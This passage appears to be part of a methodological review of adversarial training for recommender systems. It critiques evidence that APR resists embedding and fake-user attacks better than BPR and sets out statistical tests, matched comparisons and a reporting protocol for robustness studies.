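A more serious problem is that the conclusion holds for arbitrarily small perturbations. As ε approaches zero, the adversarial loss becomes 1 + λ times the natural loss, which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + λ. The theorem's advantage may therefore come entirely from longer steps. A later result in the paper points the same way. It bounds how much the error falls per epoch, and the bounds depend on the factor

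(1 + λ) / (1 − ηλε/‖u‖)

With the values above and ε = 0.5, adding the second loss doubles this factor, while the perturbation itself increases it by only 0.6%.

The assumption that ‖ū‖ is much larger than σ also leaves very little error to reduce. With ‖ū‖ = 10σ, embeddings with 64 entries and 25 ratings (about the average for a Gowalla venue), the prediction for a typical user is about 38 standard deviations away from being wrong even before training. Theorem 1 then compares two error rates that are both practically zero.

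With only one item, there is no ranking and no difference in popularity. The loss never levels off as BPR's does, and the model's training data includes the rating it predicts. The theorems therefore do not address overfitting, which He and colleagues use to explain APR's accuracy gain. Zhang and colleagues list the Gaussian assumptions as a limitation.

### Fewer items in more lists

APR's recommendations are more accurate but less varied. Anelli and colleagues measured coverage, the number of different items that appear in at least one user's top 10, and Shannon entropy, which is lower when a few items fill most of the places. Two to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of items, the number that would produce the same entropy if all were recommended equally often.

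| Before any attack | LastFM, BPR | LastFM, APR | MovieLens-1M, BPR | MovieLens-1M, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items recommended | 6,220 | 3,847 | 2,247 | 1,486 |
| Share of catalogue | 18.8% | 11.6% | 60.6% | 40.1% |
| Effective number of items | 2,602 | 1,007 | 793 | 316 |
| Novelty (EFD) | 0.5144 | 0.5987 | 0.0977 | 0.0971 |

APR recommended 38% fewer distinct items on LastFM and 34% fewer on MovieLens. The effective number of recommended items fell by about 60% on both datasets, so coverage alone understates how concentrated the recommendations became.

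The novelty measure, expected free discovery (EFD), is higher when a model recommends relevant items that few people know. On LastFM, EFD rose by 16% even though coverage fell. The increase mostly reflects better accuracy, because APR found 15% more relevant items. On MovieLens, APR found 4% more relevant items but EFD fell slightly, which suggests that the relevant items it found were somewhat more popular on average.

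Neither coverage nor entropy shows which items were recommended more often, but BPR's sampling of training pairs favours popular ones. If the software draws unchosen items uniformly, each LastFM track appears as the unchosen item about 28 times per epoch. A track with 1,000 listeners appears as the chosen item about 1,000 times, and a track with five listeners only five times. Training therefore mostly raises the scores of popular tracks and lowers those of rare ones. APR keeps updating correctly ordered pairs for longer than BPR does, so this imbalance affects the scores for longer.

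Merra studies this imbalance by comparing the average updates that popular and rarely chosen items receive before and after training switches from BPR to APR. Merra describes adversarial training as reducing recommendation quality. This need not contradict the accuracy gains, because the analysis also covers novelty, coverage and popularity bias.

### Does concentration explain the stability?

Popular items tend to have high scores for many users and long embeddings, so a perturbation of fixed length may displace them less. A model that ranks popular items well and rare ones poorly could appear robust without resisting the attack any better on either group. In the invented example below, the attack lowers NDCG by 10% for popular items and 60% for rare ones in both models. Half of the users have a popular withheld item, and the other half have a rare one.

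| NDCG before → after attack | Natural training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a popular withheld item | 0.200 → 0.180 | 0.320 → 0.288 |
| Users with a rare withheld item | 0.150 → 0.060 | 0.050 → 0.020 |
| All users | 0.175 → 0.120 | 0.185 → 0.154 |
| Relative drop, all users | 31% | 17% |

The adversarially trained model seems almost twice as robust overall, but the two models are equally fragile on popular items and on rare items. Reporting the drop separately for each group would show this. Merra divides items into four groups by popularity and reports nDCG for each, which provides a template.

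Existing results suggest that popularity explains at most part of the gap. In He and colleagues' tests, APR scored on average about five times as high as a list ranked by popularity. Even after the ε = 2 attack on Gowalla, APR's NDCG was more than three times that of the list, so most of the remaining quality must have come from personal preferences.

The two datasets of Anelli and colleagues provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. APR reduced the effective number of items by about the same proportion on both, but under PGD its relative drop was 37.6 points smaller than BPR's on LastFM and only 11.5 points smaller on MovieLens. We would expect more similar advantages if concentration were the main cause, although the datasets also differ in density and catalogue size.

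APR's behaviour during the attack makes a popularity effect more plausible. On LastFM, PGD reduced APR's effective number of items from 1,007 to about 147 and BPR's from 2,602 to about 1,188, with the attacked values based on entropy averaged over the iterations. APR still placed the withheld item in the top 10 for 17% of users. If the remaining items are mostly popular, some of that accuracy requires no information about the individual user. Comparing the attacked models with a list ranked by popularity would show how much.

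However, narrow lists can be inaccurate. BPR's lists on LastFM also narrowed late in the attack, when its accuracy was already close to zero. Anelli and colleagues suggest that the model was by then recommending a small set of items that users would not like.

### Matching the models before the attack

To remove both effects, a researcher can compare models with the same accuracy and the same concentration on clean data.

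1. Train BPR and APR with several embedding sizes and settings, and save each model at regular intervals.
2. Pick pairs whose clean NDCG differs by less than the usual variation between runs.
3. Add β log(1 + cᵢ) to the score of every item i in one of the models, where cᵢ is the item's number of interactions. Choose β so that both models have the same entropy, then check that their accuracy and coverage still agree, and repeat from step 2 if they do not.
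4. Attack both models, keeping the added term in the scores that the attacker uses to compute the gradient.

When the two models have equal clean scores, the gap between their scores under attack equals the difference in how much each score drops. The same model is then more robust by all three measures: the relative drops, their ratio and the gap itself.

The added term also tests the popularity explanation directly. A positive β narrows BPR's lists, and because the term depends only on interaction counts, no embedding attack can change it. If this version of BPR resists the attack as well as APR does, concentration is enough to explain APR's advantage. If APR still resists it better, something else must contribute, such as longer embeddings or larger score gaps between items. A researcher should also try a negative β on APR, which widens its lists to match those of ordinary BPR.

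The method used to match the accuracies also matters. Stopping APR early lowers its accuracy but also cuts short the training meant to protect it. Shrinking its embeddings avoids that problem but changes how much damage a perturbation can do. The reduction may also have to be large, since He and colleagues found that APR with 32 entries per embedding had a higher hit ratio than BPR with 64 on all three datasets. It is safer to match the accuracies twice, once by weakening APR and once by strengthening BPR, and to trust a result only if it appears both times.

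Two models with equal average NDCG can still rank the same user's withheld item differently before an attack. A further check is to include only users whose withheld item has nearly the same rank in both clean models, then compare how far the item falls in each. This removes the effect of NDCG's greater sensitivity to rank changes near the top of the list, although the selected users may not be typical.

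In 2018, He and colleagues measured an NDCG@100 of 0.0465 on Yelp for both IRGAN and APR, though APR's hit ratio was higher. IRGAN trains matrix factorisation by pitting a model that proposes items against one that is trained to distinguish them from the user's real choices. He and colleagues attacked only BPR and APR. Attacking IRGAN's embeddings as well would have shown whether a model with the same NDCG as APR, but no training on perturbed embeddings, was equally resistant.

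Zhang and colleagues' fake-user tests on MIND come closer to comparing properly matched models. Natural training and APR both had a clean NDCG@20 of 0.68%, with recall of 1.20% and 1.22%, respectively. Accuracy therefore cannot explain why APR cut the target items' exposure by more than half under two attacks and more than doubled it under a third. Their metrics do not include coverage, so differences in how the two models treat popular items could still have contributed.

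## Showing that the advantage is repeatable

In several of the fake-user comparisons, APR and natural training differ by less than the spread between runs, so repeating the experiment could reverse the result. To find out whether an advantage would reappear, a researcher has to decide which parts of the experiment to vary.

### Sources of variation

| Source | What changes | How to sample it |
|---|---|---|
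| Training seed | Starting embeddings, order of the triples | Retrain both models |
| Attack seed | Random start of PGD, filler items in fake profiles | Repeat the attack |
| Target items | Which items the attacker promotes | Draw new targets |
| Data split | Which interactions are withheld | Split the data again |
| Users | Which people the dataset contains | Resample the users |
| Tuning | Which settings win on the validation data | Repeat the search |

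Each kind of repetition reduces only its own share of the uncertainty. If a researcher trains with S seeds and attacks T targets, the standard error of the average gap is roughly

√(σₛ²/S + σₜ²/T)

where σₛ is the standard deviation between seeds and σₜ the one between targets. Suppose they are 0.03 and 0.10. With five seeds and five targets, the standard error is 0.047. Training with 50 seeds only lowers it to 0.045, while attacking 50 targets lowers it to 0.019.

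Wang and colleagues attacked 300 videos, whereas Zhang and colleagues promoted five items. The PamaCF paper does not specify whether those five stayed the same in every run. If they did, its error bars do not include the variation between targets.

Tuning can affect results more than the random seed does. Natural training's NDCG on Gowalla rose by one point, which is more than ten times the standard deviation between runs. The rise is unexplained but probably came from different settings.

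### Many users cannot replace many runs

Showing that the advantage is repeatable takes more than training each model once and running a significance test across thousands of users. Under the random attack on Gowalla, T-HR@50 was 0.148% for natural training and 0.201% for APR. With 29,858 users and five targets, there are about 149,000 user–target pairs, so the target made the list in about 221 pairs for natural training and 300 for APR. If every pair were an independent draw, chance alone would typically move these counts by 15 and 17, and the difference of 79 would have a p-value of about 0.0005.

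Across the five runs, however, APR's count had a standard deviation of about 136, eight times as large as in this calculation. Retraining moves the target's embedding, which changes its score for all users, so users' results rise and fall together. A test across users can show that one particular APR model differs from one particular BPR model, but not that training another pair would give the same result.

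### Five runs on Gowalla

The ± values in the PamaCF paper are standard deviations over five runs, according to its appendix. Zhang and colleagues do not say what varied between the runs. The following table gives 95% intervals for the difference between the two models, calculated with Welch's t-test, which assumes that their runs are independent but allows different standard deviations. A positive difference means that APR showed the target to more users.

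| Gowalla, T-HR@50 in percentage points | APR minus natural | Combined standard deviation | 95% interval | Runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.053 | 0.096 | −0.058 to 0.164 | 26 |
| Bandwagon | +0.064 | 0.072 | −0.018 to 0.146 | 10 |
| DP | −0.167 | 0.029 | −0.197 to −0.137 | fewer than 5 |
| Rev | +0.015 | 0.116 | −0.108 to 0.138 | 467 |

Only the DP result is clear, with a difference nearly six times the combined standard deviation. The difference under the random attack is only about half the combined standard deviation for that attack.

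The last column gives the number of runs that would detect a true difference of the observed size in 80% of studies, with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (s₁² + s₂²) / δ²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models and δ is the difference to detect. For the random attack, this gives 7.85 × (0.030² + 0.091²) / 0.053², or about 26 runs per model. With five runs, the chance of detecting this difference was less than one in four.

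The figure of 26 runs is uncertain because a standard deviation estimated from five runs can easily be too low by a factor of nearly three. Allowing for the uncertainty in APR's standard deviation alone gives a range of 11 to about 190 runs. The observed difference is also a poor choice for δ, since it may be mostly noise. A better choice is the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and a larger pilot would give better estimates of the standard deviations.

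Applying the same calculation to all eleven combinations of dataset and attack changes the earlier assessment of APR, which was that it reduced exposure in seven cases and increased it in four.

| Compared with natural training, 11 comparisons | Clearly lower exposure | Unclear | Clearly higher exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| APR | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| VAT | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| PamaCF | 11 | 0 | 0 |

"Clearly" means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Some of the eleven comparisons may meet this standard by chance, so a strict correction divides the 5% significance level by 11. All four of APR's clear results remain significant after this correction, as do three of VAT's and six of PamaCF's. APR's one clear failure, under the random attack on MIND, is therefore unlikely to be noise. The evidence that adversarial training reduces exposure is much stronger for PamaCF than for APR.

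### Pairing the runs

The two models in a run can share the data split, the targets, the starting checkpoint and, for simple attacks, the fake users. Their scores will then tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. The test uses the five or ten differences, one per run, and their variance is

s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across runs. When the standard deviations are equal, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs needed by 90%. Pairing would help less under the random attack on Gowalla, where APR's standard deviation is three times that of natural training. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 26 runs to about 18, and 0.9 would reduce them to 12. The published standard deviations do not reveal r, so researchers should publish the score of every run.

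To include variation between users as well as between runs, a researcher can use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results.

1. Save every user's result for both models in every run.
2. Draw as many runs as there are, with replacement, keeping the two models of each run together.
3. Draw users with replacement, and use this one sample for all the selected runs and both models.
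4. For a promotion attack, draw the targets in the same way.
5. Compute the gap from these results.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If the conclusion concerns only the people already in the dataset, step 3 is unnecessary.

The bootstrap works poorly with very few runs. With three runs, one resample in nine consists of the same run three times, and the method understates the standard error by about 18% on average. Wang and colleagues resampled three seeds and 300 targets. For strategic training, the attacker's average gain was 16.4 points, and the seeds ranged from 13.3 to 19.6, so the third was about 16.3. A t-interval based on these three values runs from 8.6 to 24.2 points. This interval is wide, but it lies below the naturally trained model's, which starts at 27.6. The conclusion that strategic training reduces the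 gain therefore holds, though the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### Which users the attack affects

Suppose an attack lowers average NDCG from 0.100 to 0.090. Every user may have lost 10% of their ranking quality, or 10% of users may have lost all of it while the rest were unaffected. The average is the same in both cases, so it can hide a complete failure for some users.

For each model, a study should show the distribution of changes across users and the average loss among the worst-hit tenth. On Gowalla, that tenth is about 3,000 people. The worst-hit users may differ between the models, so the study should also report how the naturally trained model's worst-hit users fare under the adversarially trained model, and vice versa. Otherwise adversarial training could protect one group at the expense of another without anyone noticing.

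Selecting the worst-hit users and measuring their loss in the same run exaggerates the loss, because some of them were just unlucky in that run. The researcher can select them using half of the runs and measure their loss in the other half. NDCG is a coarse measure for one user with a single withheld item, since it is zero whenever the item ranks outside the top k. The change in the logarithm of the item's rank gives more information.

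Recommendation lists also change without an attacker. Oh, Ustun, McAuley and Kumar reported in 2022 that altering one user's interaction could drastically change other users' lists after retraining. A study therefore needs a baseline, such as retraining each model after removing one random interaction and measuring how much the top-k lists overlap. Only changes beyond that baseline are evidence of damage by the attack.

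For promotion attacks, the useful measure is how often each user sees the target across runs. Under the random attack on Gowalla, about 44 users saw the average target after natural training. Over ten runs, those could be the same 44 people or up to 440 different people. Users also move in and out of the affected group during training, so a list of victims from one checkpoint is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues grouped users by training loss and left out groups with less than 0.5% of all users (about 150 people on Gowalla), because such small groups can give unstable results.

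### Copied baselines and uneven tuning

The BPR and APR results that appear in both the VAT and PamaCF papers match down to the standard deviations, so they almost certainly come from the same runs and are not independent replications. For StDenoise under the random attack on Yelp2018, however, the PamaCF paper reports a T-HR@50 of 0.108% and the VAT paper reports 0.015%, both with a standard deviation of 0.038, so one of the two is probably a copying error. The papers also label the same accuracy figures differently, as Recall@20 in one and HR@20 in the other. These measures differ when users have several withheld items, as they do here. Both papers link to public code, so someone else could settle these points by running it.

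Failures to reproduce results are not unusual in this field. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Properly tuned simple methods often outperformed six of those seven.

APR has an extra setting, perturbation size, which can allow more tuning attempts than natural training. The search ranges in the PamaCF paper include five learning rates and six values of weight decay, which makes 30 combinations for natural training. APR also has ten possible perturbation sizes, which makes 300. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they tried every combination. Giving each method the same number of random trials, and repeating the search on each data split, would show how much of an advantage depends on tuning.

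Wang and colleagues set their tuning rule before running any attack, which prevents a researcher from choosing the setting that best resists the test attack. For each defence, they chose the strongest setting that kept validation NDCG@10 within 5% of a reference model that uses only the packaging. The choice of reference still matters, because UAT-MC's setting followed this rule but lowered NDCG@10 by 13% compared with the undefended model that also uses the video.

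They also fixed γ, the limit on the packaging's influence in Evidence-First Ranking, at 0.1 in advance, and reported results for three other values. Their headline reduction of 81% in the attacker's gain comes from γ = 0.02. At γ = 0.1, the gain was 17.4 points, a reduction of 40% and close to what UAT-MC achieved. Reporting all four values lets readers see this difference, but the headline should use the value fixed in advance.

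### What evaluation libraries cover

Software that runs many attacks in the same way removes some differences between studies. Cheng and colleagues compare three libraries for fake-user attacks.

| Library | Year | Data it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RecAD | 2023 | Star ratings |
| ARLib | 2023 | Implicit feedback |
| ShillingREC | 2024 | Both |

The ShillingREC library includes matrix factorisation, NeuMF, LightGCN and SGL (a graph model with an additional self-supervised loss). Its listed models do not include APR, so a researcher would have to add it. The library saves each poisoned dataset, which makes it easy to train the adversarially and naturally trained models on the same fake users. But if every repetition reuses that file, the results will not reflect variation between sets of fake users. The attack seed should be part of the saved configuration.

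In Cheng and colleagues' own tests, fake accounts numbered 20% of the users in the training data, compared with 1% in the PamaCF and VAT tests. The number of target items was 0.5% of the number of fake accounts. On MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users, that is about 190 fake accounts and a single target, so the result may depend heavily on which item was chosen. The tables contain no repeated runs or intervals.

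Some of the results show why repetition is needed. On MovieLens-1M, the target hit ratio at 50 for matrix factorisation was 0.0076 without an attack. It fell after three attacks meant to promote the targets, to 0.0071 with the random attack, 0.0062 with a version of Rev and 0.0020 with the bandwagon attack. AUSH, which generates fake profiles with a neural network, raised it to 0.4456. Cheng and colleagues conclude that SGL is more robust than the other models. On the film-review dataset CiaoDVD, however, SGL was less robust than matrix factorisation against Rev, with target hit ratios of 0.4134 and 0.1126, but more robust against AUSH, with 0.0065 and 0.1861.

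Failed attacks also distort Rank Improvement, a robustness measure that Cheng and colleagues describe:

RI = 1 − (HR with defence − HR without attack) / (HR under attack − HR without attack)

A perfect defence returns the target's hit ratio to its original value and scores 1. Under the bandwagon attack on MovieLens-1M, the score's denominator is negative because the attack lowered the target's hit ratio. A defence that kept the target off every list would score −0.36 and appear harmful. Researchers should check that the attack works on the naturally trained model before calculating the score.

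As Cheng and colleagues describe them, the three libraries don't cover embedding attacks or altered images and text. Elliot does include multi-step embedding attacks, so a full study of the gap must combine several tools. All of them rely on simulated attackers because, Cheng and colleagues point out, researchers lack data on real fraudulent users.

### A protocol for the full comparison

1. **State the attacker.** Specify what the attacker can change, how much, with what knowledge of the model, and whether the aim is to damage all rankings or to promote one item.
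2. **Train the pair and the controls.** Match the two models, add the controls with tuned L2 regularisation and random noise, and give every model the same number of tuning trials under a rule written down beforehand.
3. **Fix the test in advance.** Before the first attack, choose the budgets, the main measure, the targets, the smallest difference that matters and the number of runs. Use separate pilot runs to estimate the variation.
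4. **Run known and unseen attacks.** Include the attack used in training, a stronger version of it, a different kind that played no part in training or tuning, and one adapted to the defence. Apply the checks on attack strength to both models.
5. **Report clean and attacked scores.** Give both scores for every model with 95% intervals for the paired differences, along with the worst-hit tenth of users and the results for each target.
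6. **Repeat across datasets and architectures.** Use at least one sparse dataset and one model other than matrix factorisation, and report each combination separately before averaging.
7. **Publish the individual results.** Release the code, settings, seeds, fake profiles and per-run scores, including the runs that failed.

The computing time needed is considerable but manageable. At 26 runs per model, detecting the random-attack difference on Gowalla would take 52 training runs, and covering all four attacks would take 208. If each run took four hours, all 208 would take about five weeks on one graphics processor, plus the time to generate the optimised attacks.

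Suppose a platform considers a reduction in T-HR@50 worthwhile only if it is at least 0.05 percentage points, or about 15 users per target on Gowalla. Adversarial training offers a worthwhile advantage against the attack being tested if the whole 95% interval for the reduction lies above 0.05, and no worthwhile advantage if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes 0.05, the result is inconclusive. A p-value above 5% does not by itself show that the models are equally robust.

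By this rule, APR has a worthwhile advantage under DP on Gowalla, where it reduced exposure by 0.137 to 0.197 points. It has none under the random attack on MIND, where it increased exposure by 0.035 to 0.067 points. The result for the random attack on Gowalla is undecided, because the interval runs from an increase of 0.164 points to a reduction of 0.058.

Even a favourable interval is not enough if a control model resists the attacks equally well, or if the advantage appears only under the attack used in training.
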